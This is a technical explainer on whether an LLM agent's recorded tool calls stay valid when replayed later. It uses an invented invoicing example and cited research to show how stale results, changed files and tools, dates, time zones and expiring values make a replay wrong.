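# Whether an LLM agent's recorded tool calls stay valid when replayed later

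## What a recorded tool-call sequence is and when it counts as valid

A large language model (LLM) only produces text. To let it do things like send an e-mail or update a spreadsheet, developers connect it to ordinary software, and the combination is called an LLM agent. Willison (2025), who had once crowdsourced 211 definitions of "agent", settled in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* on something that “runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal”.

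A tool is an operation that the developer offers to the model, such as looking up an exchange rate or writing a file. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for offering tools to models, each tool has a name and a schema that defines the inputs it accepts. A tool call is the model's request to run a tool, and its arguments are the inputs the model supplies. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, the developer's code (or Anthropic's servers) runs the operation, and the result goes back to the model, which then makes another call or finishes. Some calls only fetch information. Others have side effects, such as sending, writing or deleting data, and running one of these calls twice may repeat its effects.

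Since every request passes through ordinary code, that code can keep a log. The log is the recording: the ordered list of tool calls an agent made, each with its arguments and its result. Written as a list of triples, with t for the tool, a for the arguments and r for the result, a recording of n calls is

R = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses this notation for an agent's execution, and *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) stores the same triples with a step number in front. Recordings sometimes contain less. Khatchadourian's logs preserved the tool names but not always the arguments and results, which is enough to compare two runs but not to rerun either. Even a full list of triples leaves out the model's reasoning. If the model multiplied two numbers to get an argument, the recording contains only the product.

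### An invented example: the invoicing job

Suppose a small consultancy bills a client $1,000 each quarter, converted to euros at that day's exchange rate and payable within thirty days. On 2 March 2026, an agent does the billing in five tool calls.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_file | clients.csv | the client's row: e-mail address, fee of 1,000 dollars |
| 2 | get_rate | dollars to euros | 0.92 |
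| 3 | write_file | invoice.txt; “920 euros, due 1 April 2026” | written |
| 4 | append_line | ledger.csv; “2 March 2026, 920 euros” | added |
| 5 | send_email | the client's address as of 2 March; invoice.txt attached | sent |

On 2 June the firm has to send the next invoice, and it replays the recording instead of calling the agent. The rate is now 0.88, and clients.csv has a new e-mail address for the client. A correct invoice that day is for 880 euros, is due by 2 July, and goes to the new address.

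### Why people replay recordings

People usually replay recorded tool calls to save money. Wang and colleagues estimate that a job that runs every half hour, or 1,440 times a month, uses 720,000 tokens a month, or 500 a run. Tokens are the units of text by which providers charge. Recording the job once uses 1,050 tokens, and the replays use none. The saving depends on how often the job repeats. Over a month, it is more than 99% for the half-hourly job and 93% for a daily one. On the same figures, the quarterly invoice would not save tokens until its third run.

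Replay is also faster. Wang and colleagues found that a three-step weather query took an average of 7.82 seconds with the model and 0.90 seconds without it. In *EchoPath*, Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026) recorded clicks and typing in graphical programs and replayed them on a benchmark of desktop tasks, which cut median token use by more than 90% and median running time by about 60%. They changed the screen resolution between recording and replay to rule out blind copying of coordinates, but kept the tasks the same.

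Replay also keeps the tool calls the same each time, whereas an agent may call different tools, or call them in a different order, even when it reaches the same decision. Khatchadourian ran agents repeatedly on synthetic financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data-repair cases three times each. It reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the cases but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in the verdict "quarantine", but only one called the tool that escalates a problem to a human.

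Record-and-replay predates LLMs. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Get Experience from Practice*, trace it to debuggers, which log the events a program cannot reproduce by itself, and to office automation, where a bot repeats a clerk's clicks and keystrokes. They also cite privacy as an advantage, because a replay on the user's own machine sends less data to a remote model. edunteman (2025), whose company built agents for old Windows applications, writes in *Show HN* that businesses already had automation scripts and that these worked in most cases.

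Other users want to reproduce a run that has already happened. An engineer whose agent issued a bad refund wants to see that run again, but restarting the agent seldom reproduces it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives three reasons: model output varies even at the settings meant to suppress randomness, tools read data that has since changed, and retries alter the number of steps. Replay is also used for crash recovery. Temporal, a service for running long workflows, keeps a complete history of each one. If the process running a workflow dies, Temporal replays the code against that history to rebuild the state just before the crash, then continues from there.

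### Re-execution and playback

The word “replay” covers two operations here. Re-execution runs the recorded calls again against live tools, while playback returns the stored results without running any tool. Taiwrash describes playback in *agrepl*, the documentation of a debugging tool: “Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution.” If the firm re-executes its recording on 2 June, an e-mail goes out, whereas if it plays the recording back, get_rate returns 0.92 and send_email returns “sent” without sending anything.

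The choice matters when a run crashes. Suppose the process had died on 2 March after step 4, with the ledger updated but the e-mail unsent. Re-executing the job from the start would add a second ledger line for the same invoice. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) warns that a task replayed after a failure may repeat its external side effects. For this reason, LangChain's *Durable execution* tells developers to wrap operations with side effects in units called tasks, whose results come from storage when a workflow resumes. *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly returns recorded results for the part of the run it keeps, restores the files to match, and runs everything after that point live.

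Such mixtures are common, and a replay mode's name does not always make clear which calls are live. In its September evaluation, *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a recorder for agent runs in a "mocked" mode on ten recorded scenarios. The replays used stored answers in place of the model, and none attempted a live model call. The tool calls still went to the live environment, and eight of the replays failed to finish because they depended on an unreachable host. If that host had been a working mail server, the replays would have sent real email. *NovaFabric* also describes a later release in which the mocked mode returns recorded results for some tools as well.

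Validity means different things for playback and re-execution. A playback is valid if it returns the same results the tools returned at the time. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports perfect fidelity in this sense across 250 replays. A playback of the March run should return 0.92 even if the exchange rate has since changed. It can fail if the agent makes a request that has no counterpart in the recording, for instance because a developer has edited the agent's code and it now makes an extra call. Chawla and Koul's software raises an error when the number of calls under a given name no longer matches the recording. The validity of a re-execution depends on present conditions, so matching the March results does not help establish it.

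### What makes a re-execution valid

A replay is valid if it does what the task requires at the time of the replay and has no unintended effects. Rerunning the five calls unchanged on 2 June produces a bill for 920 euros that is already two months overdue and is addressed to a mailbox the client no longer uses, so that replay is invalid.

Whether a replay is valid depends on when it happens as well as on what was recorded. A replay can be invalid even if the recorded values are still correct. Ten minutes after the original run, the rate, the due date and the address are all still right, but re-executing the calls would bill the client twice. Validity also depends on the task, which the recording does not contain. If the contract had fixed the exchange rate at 0.92 for the year, 920 euros would be the right amount in June, but the five triples don't show whether the contract did so.

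Some researchers instead test whether the old calls give the old results. For coding agents, Martin Monperrus's *reproducible agent trajectory* requires that the recorded edits, applied to the same starting version of the code, yield byte-identical files, and that the recorded commands print byte-identical output. *Trace2Eval* (2026) rebuilds a user's workspace from a log, replays the original calls in it, scores each result against the recorded one and averages the scores, so a score of 1 means the whole run came out as before. These tests are sensible for people who need scientific evidence or a faithful copy of an old environment, but they do not settle whether a replay is valid. On 2 June get_rate returns 0.88, which is correct even though it differs from the recording. And if neither the rate nor the address had changed, all five calls could return exactly what they returned in March,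 yet the invoice would still have a due date of 1 April, which had already passed.

Determinism is a weaker property still, and people confuse it with validity more easily. A replay is deterministic if it makes the same calls in the same order every time. Wang and colleagues prove that their engine does this. It fills in the current date and the results of earlier steps where it has recognised them, and leaves the rest of the recording fixed, so the number and order of steps never change. In 100 consecutive replays, the tool sequence was identical. But any list of steps without branches runs the same way each time, whatever the tools return and whether or not the outcome is right. The paper lists “No output validation” and the risk of “silent degradation” among its limitations. An unaltered replay of the invoicing job would be deterministic and would send the same wrong bill every quarter.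 Conversely, an agent that fetched the exchange rate before reading clients.csv would change the sequence but do no harm.

### Drift, and failures that do or do not show

Drift is any change in data, files, tools, permissions or interfaces since the agent made the recording. The new exchange rate and the new e-mail address are both drift. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server's set of tools may change over time and may differ with the permissions that the caller presents. Feng and colleagues regard a changed environment as normal for agents and therefore expect exact replay to succeed less often. Plenty of drift is harmless. For example, correcting another client's row in clients.csv doesn't affect the invoice. A replay can also go wrong without drift, as the due date does when the replay simply runs on a later day.

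A replay can fail loudly, by raising an error or stopping, or silently, by reporting success despite a wrong outcome. If the client's old mailbox no longer exists and the mail server rejects the message immediately, step 5 fails loudly. If the mailbox still accepts mail, the step returns “sent” and the failure is silent. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool mark a result as a failure with the isError flag, and the specification gives examples such as a failed service, a date in the wrong format or a breach of a business rule. The file-writing tool in step 3 would not set this flag over a wrong amount, because the write succeeds whether the file contains “920 euros” or “880 euros”.

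### Four views on when replay is safe

People who build these systems disagree about what safeguards are needed before a recording is replayed on live tools. Wang and colleagues hold that a periodic job whose steps stay the same can run from its recording without a model. *Muscle Memory*, hypermodern-dev's documentation for a replay library, treats a recorded call as safe to reuse only when a check finds that the relevant features of the environment still match those at the time of recording. A more cautious view, which draws on work such as *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025), is that the old run should supply a reusable plan while a model controls every new run. A fourth view is that replay should happen only in a restored or isolated environment, away from live systems. For example, the debugging tool that Mudasiru describes replays stored runs with no outbound network access.

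## How stale results, changed files and altered tools break a recording

An agent chooses each tool call after seeing the results of earlier ones. Re-executing a recording repeats the same calls without letting the agent choose again, so the calls still depend on the recorded results, even when the live tools return different ones.

### Copied, computed and deciding values

In step 5 of the invoicing job, the model copied the recipient's e-mail address from the result of step 1. The amount in step 3 appears in no earlier result because the model computed it from the fee and the rate (1,000 × 0.92 = 920). A result can also determine what the agent does next. Suppose that on 2 March the agent had also read ledger.csv, found that the client had not yet paid the December invoice, and sent an e-mail with the text "A reminder about our December invoice for 930 euros."

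The copied address is the easiest of these to find afterwards. A program can search the arguments of step 5 for strings that occurred in earlier results and replace them with whatever step 1 returns now, although this can go wrong if the same string occurs in two results. The amount is harder because the model calculated it, and a single recording doesn't show which formula it used. Both 1,000 × 0.92 and 1,000 − 80 give 920, but if the rate changes to 0.88, the first formula gives 880 and the second still gives 920.

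The reminder's arguments are the client's address and a sentence about a December invoice, and neither depends on whether the invoice has been paid. The payment status determined whether the agent sent the reminder at all. If the client pays in April, a replay on 2 June sends the reminder anyway. The opposite error, a missing reminder, is harder to spot. If the client had paid before 2 March, the recording would contain no reminder, and replaying it would never send one, however many invoices went unpaid. Results can also determine how many times the agent makes a call. An agent that finds three unpaid invoices sends three reminders, and the replay sends the same three even when two or five invoices are open.

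Developers meet the same problem when they change one step of an old run and re-execute the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the recorded state alone does not show which later events the change invalidated, and suggests that each entry refer to the inputs it used. Those inputs are hard to identify for an LLM agent. The model had every earlier result in its context when it chose the next call, so a complete list would include all of them, even those that did not affect its choice.

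Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, accept that long list. They built a system for several agents that edit the same code, in which every file has a version number. If S is the set of files an agent has read, a write by that agent is valid only if

version of g when read = version of g now, for every file g in S.

They call it a direct conflict when the file the agent wants to write has changed, and a stale dependency when some other file in S has changed. The June invoice has a stale dependency because clients.csv has changed since March, although invoice.txt has not. The rule applies however the agent used a file, so it also covers files the agent read only to decide what to do. The drawback is that a new telephone number for some other client blocks the invoice too. The rule does not cover the exchange rate, which does not come from a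 file.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured run in which a copied value and a deciding value both went stale. Two agents were working on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs an organisation's services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad software image. The first agent had to find and repair the affected services, so it began by listing what was running. The second had to prepare a trial copy of one of them. It read that service's image at 4.5 seconds and created the copy from it at 6.1 seconds, so the copy had the bad image too. At 8.2 seconds the first agent repaired the three services on its list, but it missed the trial copy, which had been created after the list was made. The first agent's final check showed the copy, but the agent judged it to be outside the task. Both agents reported success, and the copy would have raised no alarm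 until it began to take live traffic.

Those agents ran live and relied on results that were a few seconds old, while the results in the June replay are three months old.

### The replay on 2 June

| Step | What the live tool returns | What the replay writes or sends | What the task requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. read_file | the client's row, with the new address | nothing | nothing |
| 2. get_rate | 0.88 | nothing | nothing |
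| 3. write_file | written | "920 euros, due 1 April 2026" | 880 euros, due 2 July 2026 |
| 4. append_line | added | "2 March 2026, 920 euros" | 2 June 2026, 880 euros |
| 5. send_email | sent | the invoice, to the old address | the invoice, to the new address |

Steps 1 and 2 correctly return the new address and the new rate, but the recording doesn't pass either value to the later steps. Steps 3 to 5 still use values from the day of recording, so the bill is 40 euros too high, even though all five calls can report success.

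A partial repair can make matters worse. If the replay software replaces copied values but cannot recompute the amount, it sends the e-mail to the right address with the old amount of 920 euros, and the client may pay the wrong bill.

### When a file has changed

An edit by line number usually fails silently. The insert command in Anthropic's *Text editor tool* takes a path, a line number and the text to insert after that line, but no description of what should be on the line. Suppose the March invoice is on line 2 of the ledger, and the recording inserts "sent by e-mail" after line 2. If the bookkeeper later adds a forgotten invoice at the top, the March invoice moves to line 3, and the replay puts the note under the December invoice. A tool can detect that a file has become too short for the recorded line number, but not that the lines have moved.

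Stale results also affect live agents. *CORVUS* (2026) describes coding agents whose history keeps a file's old contents after the file has changed, so they refer to names or line numbers that no longer exist. A live agent can reread the file and correct itself. In the runs the paper analyses, 834 of 3,207 file reads were repeats, some of them because a file had changed. A replay may also repeat the read, but its next call still uses the recorded line number.

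An edit by exact string match is safer because the call includes the text to be replaced. Anthropic's str_replace command requires that text to match the file exactly, including whitespace and indentation. If someone has rewritten the passage, the tool finds no match and returns an error. But the tool checks only that passage. For example, a recorded edit might change "discount: none" to "discount: 5%" because the client's contract allowed a discount in March. If the contract has since ended, the old text still matches and the edit goes through.

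The passage to be replaced may also appear more times in the file than it did when the call was recorded. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026, Claude Code, OpenHands and Mistral Vibe return an error unless the old text is unique in the file. The tool described in Roo Code's *edit file* lets the caller state how many replacements to expect and fails if the number differs. Without such a rule, an extra match makes the edit go wrong without an error. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tries to replace one function call while the software around it "silently patches every match".

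Many editing tools look for a near match when they find no exact one, since models often misquote whitespace. OpenCode and Hermes, two of the agents in *Harness Engineering*, each try nine matching methods in turn, as does the tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026). One of that tool's methods finds a passage by its first and last lines and accepts it at a similarity score of 0.5. In a live session, this lets edits succeed despite a stray space. In a replay, if a colleague has rewritten the middle of the passage, the tool may still accept the match and overwrite the colleague's work with the recorded text, without reporting an error. Gemini CLI asks a model to repair an edit that has failed to match, so a replay meant to run without a model may end up calling one.

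Overwriting a whole file replaces its contents without checking them. This makes it the usual cause of a lost update, in which someone's change disappears because a later write starts from a version that predates it. Suppose the agent had rewritten the entire ledger on 2 March instead of appending a line, and during the spring the bookkeeper recorded two payments and added an invoice for a workshop. Replaying the overwrite would restore the 2 March version and erase the bookkeeper's changes.

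| Line of ledger.csv | After the March run | On 1 June | After the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 December 2025, 930 euros | 2 December 2025, 930 euros, paid | 2 December 2025, 930 euros |
| 2 | 2 March 2026, 920 euros | 2 March 2026, 920 euros, paid | 2 March 2026, 920 euros |
| 3 | | 15 April 2026, 300 euros | |

Both payments and the workshop invoice are gone, the June invoice is missing, and the tool has returned "written". If the firm then runs a reminder job, the client will get reminders for two invoices it has already paid.

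Some tools check for changed files, but the check may not work in a replay. The write tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) raises an error if someone has modified the file since the agent last read it in full. But if the recording includes that read, the replay performs it again just before the write. The tool then finds no change since the June read and writes the March contents. Mistral Vibe's write tool only creates new files, so on 2 June it would return an error at step 3 because invoice.txt already exists, even though the step was meant to overwrite it.

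An append preserves what other people have written and almost never fails, but its typical error is to repeat an entry. On 2 June, step 4 adds the line "2 March 2026, 920 euros" a second time, so the ledger shows two March invoices and none for June. Lyu and colleagues distinguish writes like this, whose effect builds on what is already there, from blind writes, which set a value regardless of what it replaces. They say that replaying a blind write is harmless, whereas sending the same request to create an entry twice creates two entries. This holds when the repetition is immediate. The ledger overwrite was also a blind write, but it did more damage than the append because the bookkeeper had worked on the file between the recording and the replay.

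The same recorded call can even do something different on replay. In Roo Code's tool, an edit with an empty search string creates the file if it doesn't exist and appends to it if it does. If the agent had used this tool for invoice.txt, the March run would have created the invoice, and the June replay would add a second copy below the first.

### When a tool has changed

The most obvious change is the removal of a tool. According to *Harness Engineering*, Mistral Vibe dropped its search-and-replace tool for a stricter one between April and July 2026. A call to the old tool recorded in April therefore cannot run in the July version.

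Renaming a parameter often causes a visible error too. If send_email used to require "to" and now requires "recipient", a server that checks its inputs rejects the old call. Renaming an optional parameter is more dangerous because the call may still appear to succeed. If "attachment" becomes "attachments" and the server ignores names it does not recognise, the e-mail goes out without its attachment and the tool returns "sent". *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies renamed parameters, outdated examples in tool descriptions and the arrival of similar-looking tools. The last two can mislead a model that is choosing a tool, but they don't affect a replay, which doesn't read descriptions or choose tools. The paper's system validates and repairs invalid calls, but a replay without a model can't make those repairs.

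A change to a tool's defaults can alter what a replayed call does without causing an error. A recording contains only the arguments the model supplied, so if the model left one out, the result depends on which version of the tool is running. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports a case in GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol. When a create_repository call gives only a name, version 1.4.0 requests a private repository, but version 1.3.0 requests a public one. Replaying a call recorded under 1.4.0 would therefore publish the code if an administrator had since gone back to 1.3.0. Both versions kept the repository private when the arguments included "private: true". A preview release of Microsoft's Azure server made a similar change, turning off public network access by default where the previous version leaves it on.

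Kim and Kang studied calls that wait for approval while someone updates the server. In one experiment, they held back 12 calls during an update that changed a default, and all 12 had the effect of the new default. A recorded call carries the same risk and usually waits much longer. The protocol does little to prevent this, because an ordinary call includes the tool's name and arguments but nothing that identifies the server's release. Comparing the old and new schemas doesn't always reveal the change either. Two releases of a Git server had the same relevant description, but one treated a certain argument as a command-line option and created a file, while the other rejected it.

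A changed unit can be just as hard to see. If a payment tool switches from euros to cents, an amount of 920 is still a valid number, and the client pays 9.20 euros. Units can also change in a tool's results, but that doesn't make a replay with frozen values any less accurate. Suppose get_rate begins to return dollars per euro, about 1.136 instead of 0.88. A replay with frozen values ignores the result and still bills 920 euros. A replay that recomputes the amount bills about 1,136 euros, much further from the correct 880. A model in the loop may also miss the change. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kraishan injected faults into tools and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

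Screen coordinates in graphical programs, like line numbers in files, can become wrong when something moves. If the recording contains the position of a "Send" button and the button has moved, the click lands on whatever is there now. If that is empty space, the run may continue as if the message had been sent, and if it is a "Delete" button, the draft is lost. A replay that finds the button by its label still works if the button moves, and fails with an error if the label is gone, much as an exact string match does in a file. It can still click the wrong button if a second "Send" button has appeared.

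A withdrawn permission normally produces an error, but the error may come too late. If the firm has revoked the job's right to send e-mail, step 5 fails after steps 3 and 4 have changed the files, and the ledger lists an invoice that nobody sent. An ordinary update can also tighten permissions. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, let a certain call change data in read-only mode, but Kim and Kang found that version 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five of their runs. Reading is less predictable, because some services refuse a request for data that the caller may not see, while others return a shorter list that looks like a success.

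### What happened when researchers re-applied recorded edits

Several groups have replayed coding agents' edits, mostly to see what the code looked like partway through a run. They started from the original files, so their results show how well a replay works before any drift occurs.

Gupta and colleagues wrote a program that reads each recorded edit and applies it to a copy of the files in memory. When the program replaced only exact matches, it missed edits that the original tool had accepted, because that tool tolerated differences in whitespace and indentation. The researchers then added a fallback that collapses the whitespace in each non-blank line and looks for consecutive lines that match the text to be replaced. The recording included that text but not the original tool's rule for finding it. Replaying edits through a different tool, or a later version of the same one, can therefore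 miss some of them even when the files haven't changed.

They had more trouble with edits made through the command line. Their program recognises patches and complete files inside a command, but it doesn't execute arbitrary commands such as sed -i, which edits a file in place. For runs that solved their task, it assigns any lines missing from a file to the last recognised edit of that file or, if there is none, to the last command that mentioned it. This guarantees that the end state is correct, but some of the earlier states are approximate.

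Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, replayed the file edits of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks in Python projects. In 96.7% of the runs, the replayed files matched the agent's submitted patch exactly. They also tried to trace each block of changed lines to the step that wrote it. On a second benchmark with longer tasks in five programming languages, 311 of 932 patches contained at least one block that they could not trace. Every replayed edit was applied to the same version of the file it was written for, so the 96.7% match rate is encouraging about the mechanics of replay but is little evidence that a recording stays valid at a later date.

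Re-running commands is less exact than re-applying edits. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) executed the recorded commands in order in a fresh copy of each task's environment. After every step they compared the printed output and the state of the files with the recording, and they abandoned a run at the first mismatch. Although they masked harmless differences such as timestamps, durations and temporary paths with 26 rules, only 70 of 94 runs passed. The other 24 printed values that differ from one execution to the next, so a replay that stops at any mismatch would have stopped in about a quarter of these runs even though the environment was the same.

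In *FullStack-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had an agent copy an existing website into an empty project to create training examples of agents that build websites. They then removed every sign of the original from the recording by rewriting the file paths and deleting the calls that had read the old site. The remaining results no longer matched the calls, so their program resets the project and goes through the calls in order, executing those that change the project and recomputing the results of those that inspect it. Finally, it overwrites the recorded results with the new ones. The order matters because a file read after the fifth write has to show the effect of all five.

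This procedure updates the results but not the contents of the writes. That works for Lu and colleagues, whose agent was writing files that were already right for the new project. It would not fix the invoicing job, because the refreshed recording would show the client's new address and a rate of 0.88, followed by an invoice for 920 euros and an e-mail to the old address.

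## How dates, times and expiring credentials break a recording

The agent calculated the invoice's due date by counting thirty days forward from 2 March, not by reading it from a tool result. The recording contains only the final date, 1 April, so the June replay repeats it instead of writing 2 July.

The same thing happens to any request phrased relative to the present. Suppose that on Monday 2 March the firm also asks an agent to summarise last week's support tickets. The agent searches for tickets dated from 23 February to 1 March, and a replay on 2 June searches the same dates. The search returns a normal list without an error. A client may notice a due date that has already passed, but an outdated ticket summary is harder to spot because it looks much like a current one.

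### Dates that move, stay fixed or depend on other dates

A moving date, such as the "2 March 2026" that step 4 writes in the ledger, has to change with the date of the replay. A fixed date, such as the date on which the firm and the client signed their contract, has to stay the same. A computed date depends on another date. The due date is thirty days after the invoice date, so it changes when the invoice date does. The end of a notice period, 90 days after the contract was signed, is also a computed date, but it stays the same whenever the replay runs because the signing date is fixed.

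A recording does not mark these differences, and dates of different kinds can fall on the same day. Suppose the firm and the client had signed a new contract on 2 March, and the invoice read "Invoice date: 2 March 2026. Issued under our contract of 2 March 2026." If the recording were replayed on 2 June, a program that replaced every 2 March with the current date would cite a contract that does not exist. A program that left both dates alone would produce an invoice dated three months ago, and neither program would raise an error.

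Computed dates are harder still. As with the amount in euros, several rules can give the same answer on the day of recording.

| Possible rule for the due date | Run on 2 December 2025 | Run on 2 March 2026 | Run on 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| thirty days after the invoice date | 1 January 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
| the first day of the next month | 1 January 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
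| a fixed date named in the contract | 1 April 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 1 April 2026 |

The March recording fits all three rules. Adding a recording of the December run would rule out the fixed date, but it would not show whether the client has thirty days or until the first of the month. The firm's instruction to the agent would settle this, but the recording doesn't include it. Wang and colleagues' engine has no template for an offset such as "thirty days later", so at best it would correct the invoice date and leave the due date at 1 April.

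### Benchmark tasks whose dates have passed

The best-documented cases come from benchmarks that test live agents on real websites. One widely used benchmark, WebVoyager, has 643 tasks on 15 sites. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited every task and found more than 75 with hard-coded dates. Many of those dates had passed, which made the tasks impossible as written. One task is to find a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. These tasks are instructions to an agent rather than recorded tool calls, but a recorded hotel search would contain the same dates.

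Researchers have repaired the tasks in different ways. *Agent-E* (2024) describes finding the lapsed dates by hand and adding eight months, although its printed example moves the Bali stay to 1 to 4 August, which is only seven months later. *Back to Basics* (2026) moved the dates of 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years, keeping the month, the day and the length of stay. That rule doesn't keep the day of the week. WebVoyager also asks for a hotel for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024", and in 2027 those dates run from a Wednesday to a Friday. (In 2024 they ran from a Sunday to a Tuesday, so the task had the weekend wrong from the start.)

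Akkil and colleagues replaced the Bali dates with "today plus 20 days" for arrival and "today plus 24 days" for departure. Software calculates the actual dates when someone runs the task, so they are always equally far ahead. This matters because some sites make the agent click through a calendar month by month. The answer to a request for locksmiths "open now" depends on the hour and the time zone, so they used a fixed time instead and asked for locksmiths open at 10 a.m.

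It is hard to say how much lapsed dates alone lower an agent's score. One agent in *Back to Basics* scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% after the researchers removed 107 of them, but only 16 of the 107 had outdated text. Another 43 were on a site that blocked the researchers' browser, and earlier researchers had treated the remaining 48 as impossible. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web benchmark and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. That figure includes tasks affected by redesigned websites and removed features as well as by dates.

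Some benchmark makers now plan for expiry. *Fara-7B* (2025) introduced a set of web tasks designed to stay valid at least until the end of November 2025, with possible refreshes after that. Some tasks include exact dates, while others use phrases such as "next Tuesday".

### Search windows, month ends and clocks

A replay that calculates dates from an expression such as "last week" can still get them wrong, because "last week" can mean the previous seven days or the previous Monday to Sunday. On Monday 2 March both meanings give 23 February to 1 March. On Tuesday 2 June the previous seven days are 26 May to 1 June, while the previous calendar week is 25 to 31 May. If the replay program uses the wrong meaning, it silently drops one day's tickets and adds another's.

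*WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which updates a benchmark of office tasks, corrected a similar ambiguity in 56 tasks that ask for a chart. A model that plotted up to the current day drew the same chart from the same data as the reference answer, but the grader marked it wrong because the end date in the file name differed. Dates in file names can also cause errors in a replay. If one step saves a chart under a new date and the next step attaches the file with the recorded name, the e-mail goes out with the old chart.

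Month ends cause their own errors. An agent that prepares a monthly report on 28 February may search from the 1st to the 28th. If the replay program changes only the month, the March report leaves out the last three days. The same program would turn 31 May into 31 June, but this error is usually easy to notice because a tool that checks its inputs would reject the date. "One month after 31 January" has no obvious answer, and some date libraries return 28 February while others return 3 March.

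A replay program also has to use the right time zone. Suppose the June invoice goes out at 9 p.m. on 2 June in New York, from a server that keeps Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). On the server it is already 3 June, so the invoice date and the due date are both a day late. Daylight saving can shift a time even when the date is right. If the agent scheduled an e-mail in March for 9 a.m. in Berlin and recorded the offset as one hour ahead of UTC, a replay that changes only the date sends the June e-mail at 10 a.m., because Berlin is then two hours ahead. Recording the name of the time zone instead of the offset avoids this.

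Scheduled jobs can also start late. Cron, the usual Unix scheduler, might be set to run a monthly summary at 11.55 p.m. on 31 May, but on a busy server the job may not make its first tool call until 12.05 a.m. on 1 June. As with the other clock errors, no tool fails, but "this month" now means June and the summary is almost empty. Using the scheduled time would fix the summary but could be wrong for a late invoice, because the client's thirty days to pay may have to start when the invoice goes out.

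### What databases put in their logs

Database developers met the same problem when they built replication, in which a source server logs its changes and a replica server uses the log to maintain a copy of the data. MySQL's *Replication Formats* describes two main kinds of log. In statement-based logging, the source records the SQL commands it ran, and the replica runs them again. In row-based logging, the source records how each table row changed, and the replica applies those changes.

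Statement-based logging can fail to reproduce the results of commands that depend on when or where they run. NOW() returns the current time, so a replica that used its own clock would store a later time than the source did. MySQL therefore logs the source's timestamp with the statement. In an example from MySQL's *Replication and System Functions*, a source in New York stores NOW() at 12.00, and a replica in Stockholm also stores 12.00, although local clocks there show 18.00.

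When a MySQL replica reruns a logged statement, NOW() returns the logged time, but UUID() generates a new identifier, so the replica stores a different one from the source. The manual's workaround is to save the identifier in a variable and insert the variable, because the log includes the variable's value. SYSDATE() returns the time, as NOW() does, but it ignores the logged timestamp, so MySQL lists it as unsafe for statement-based logging, along with UUID() and the random-number function RAND().

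Row-based logging avoids these problems because the replica doesn't evaluate the functions. The MySQL manual calls it "the safest form of replication", and it is now the default. According to the manual for version 9.7, users should expect it to become the only format. Its logs can be much larger when one statement changes many rows, and they don't include the original statement unless an administrator turns on an option to record it. A mixed format logs statements by default and switches to rows in particular cases.

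rqlite, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, logs statements but rewrites them first. In an example from rqlite's *Non-deterministic functions*, datetime("now") becomes datetime(2461077.945987), where the number is a count of days that includes the time of day as a fraction. The software leaves date('2020-01-01') alone because that date is the same on every machine. It can tell the two apart because the user typed the word "now". In an agent's tool call, the model has already turned "now" into a date before anything reaches the log.

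PostgreSQL's *Comparison of Different Solutions* gives similar advice for software that sends each query to several independent servers. If the query contains CURRENT_TIMESTAMP or random(), the servers may store different values, so the software or the application should get the value from a single source and put it in the query.

### Recording the expression or the value

These databases log values because a replica must end up with the same data as the source. Playback must also reproduce the original data, as must a durable workflow engine when it rebuilds a crashed run. The June invoice is new, so re-execution must evaluate the expression "invoice date plus thirty days" on 2 June. Reusing the recorded values would produce another March bill. The contract date, however, should keep its recorded value. Whether to reuse an invoice number generated by UUID() depends on the purpose of the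 replay. A new invoice needs a new number, but a retry after a crash should keep the old one.

A recording could contain both a date and the rule used to calculate it, much as MySQL can log a statement alongside the rows it changed. The entry for a due date would hold the value "1 April 2026" and the expression "invoice date plus thirty days". The expression is harder to get. Developers could ask the model to state the rule when it makes the call, or give it a date tool that takes a starting date and a number of days. That is better than having a program guess the rule later, but the model can still state the wrong one. For an invoice dated 2 March, "the first day of next month" also gives 1 April, so a check that only compared dates would miss the error.

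A recorded expiry time can make a replayed call have a different effect while still reporting success. Valkey, a database that keeps its data in memory, can delete an entry automatically after a given number of seconds or at a given moment. According to Valkey's *EXPIREAT*, the developers added the command for setting a given moment to convert relative timeouts to absolute ones in the log from which Valkey restores its data. Absolute times suit a restore, because an entry with ten minutes left should not get a fresh hour. But if the moment has already passed, the command deletes the entry immediately and returns 1, the same reply as for a future timeout. Suppose an agent created a discount code in March and used this command to make it expire after a week. A replay in June would create the code, delete it at once and report success.

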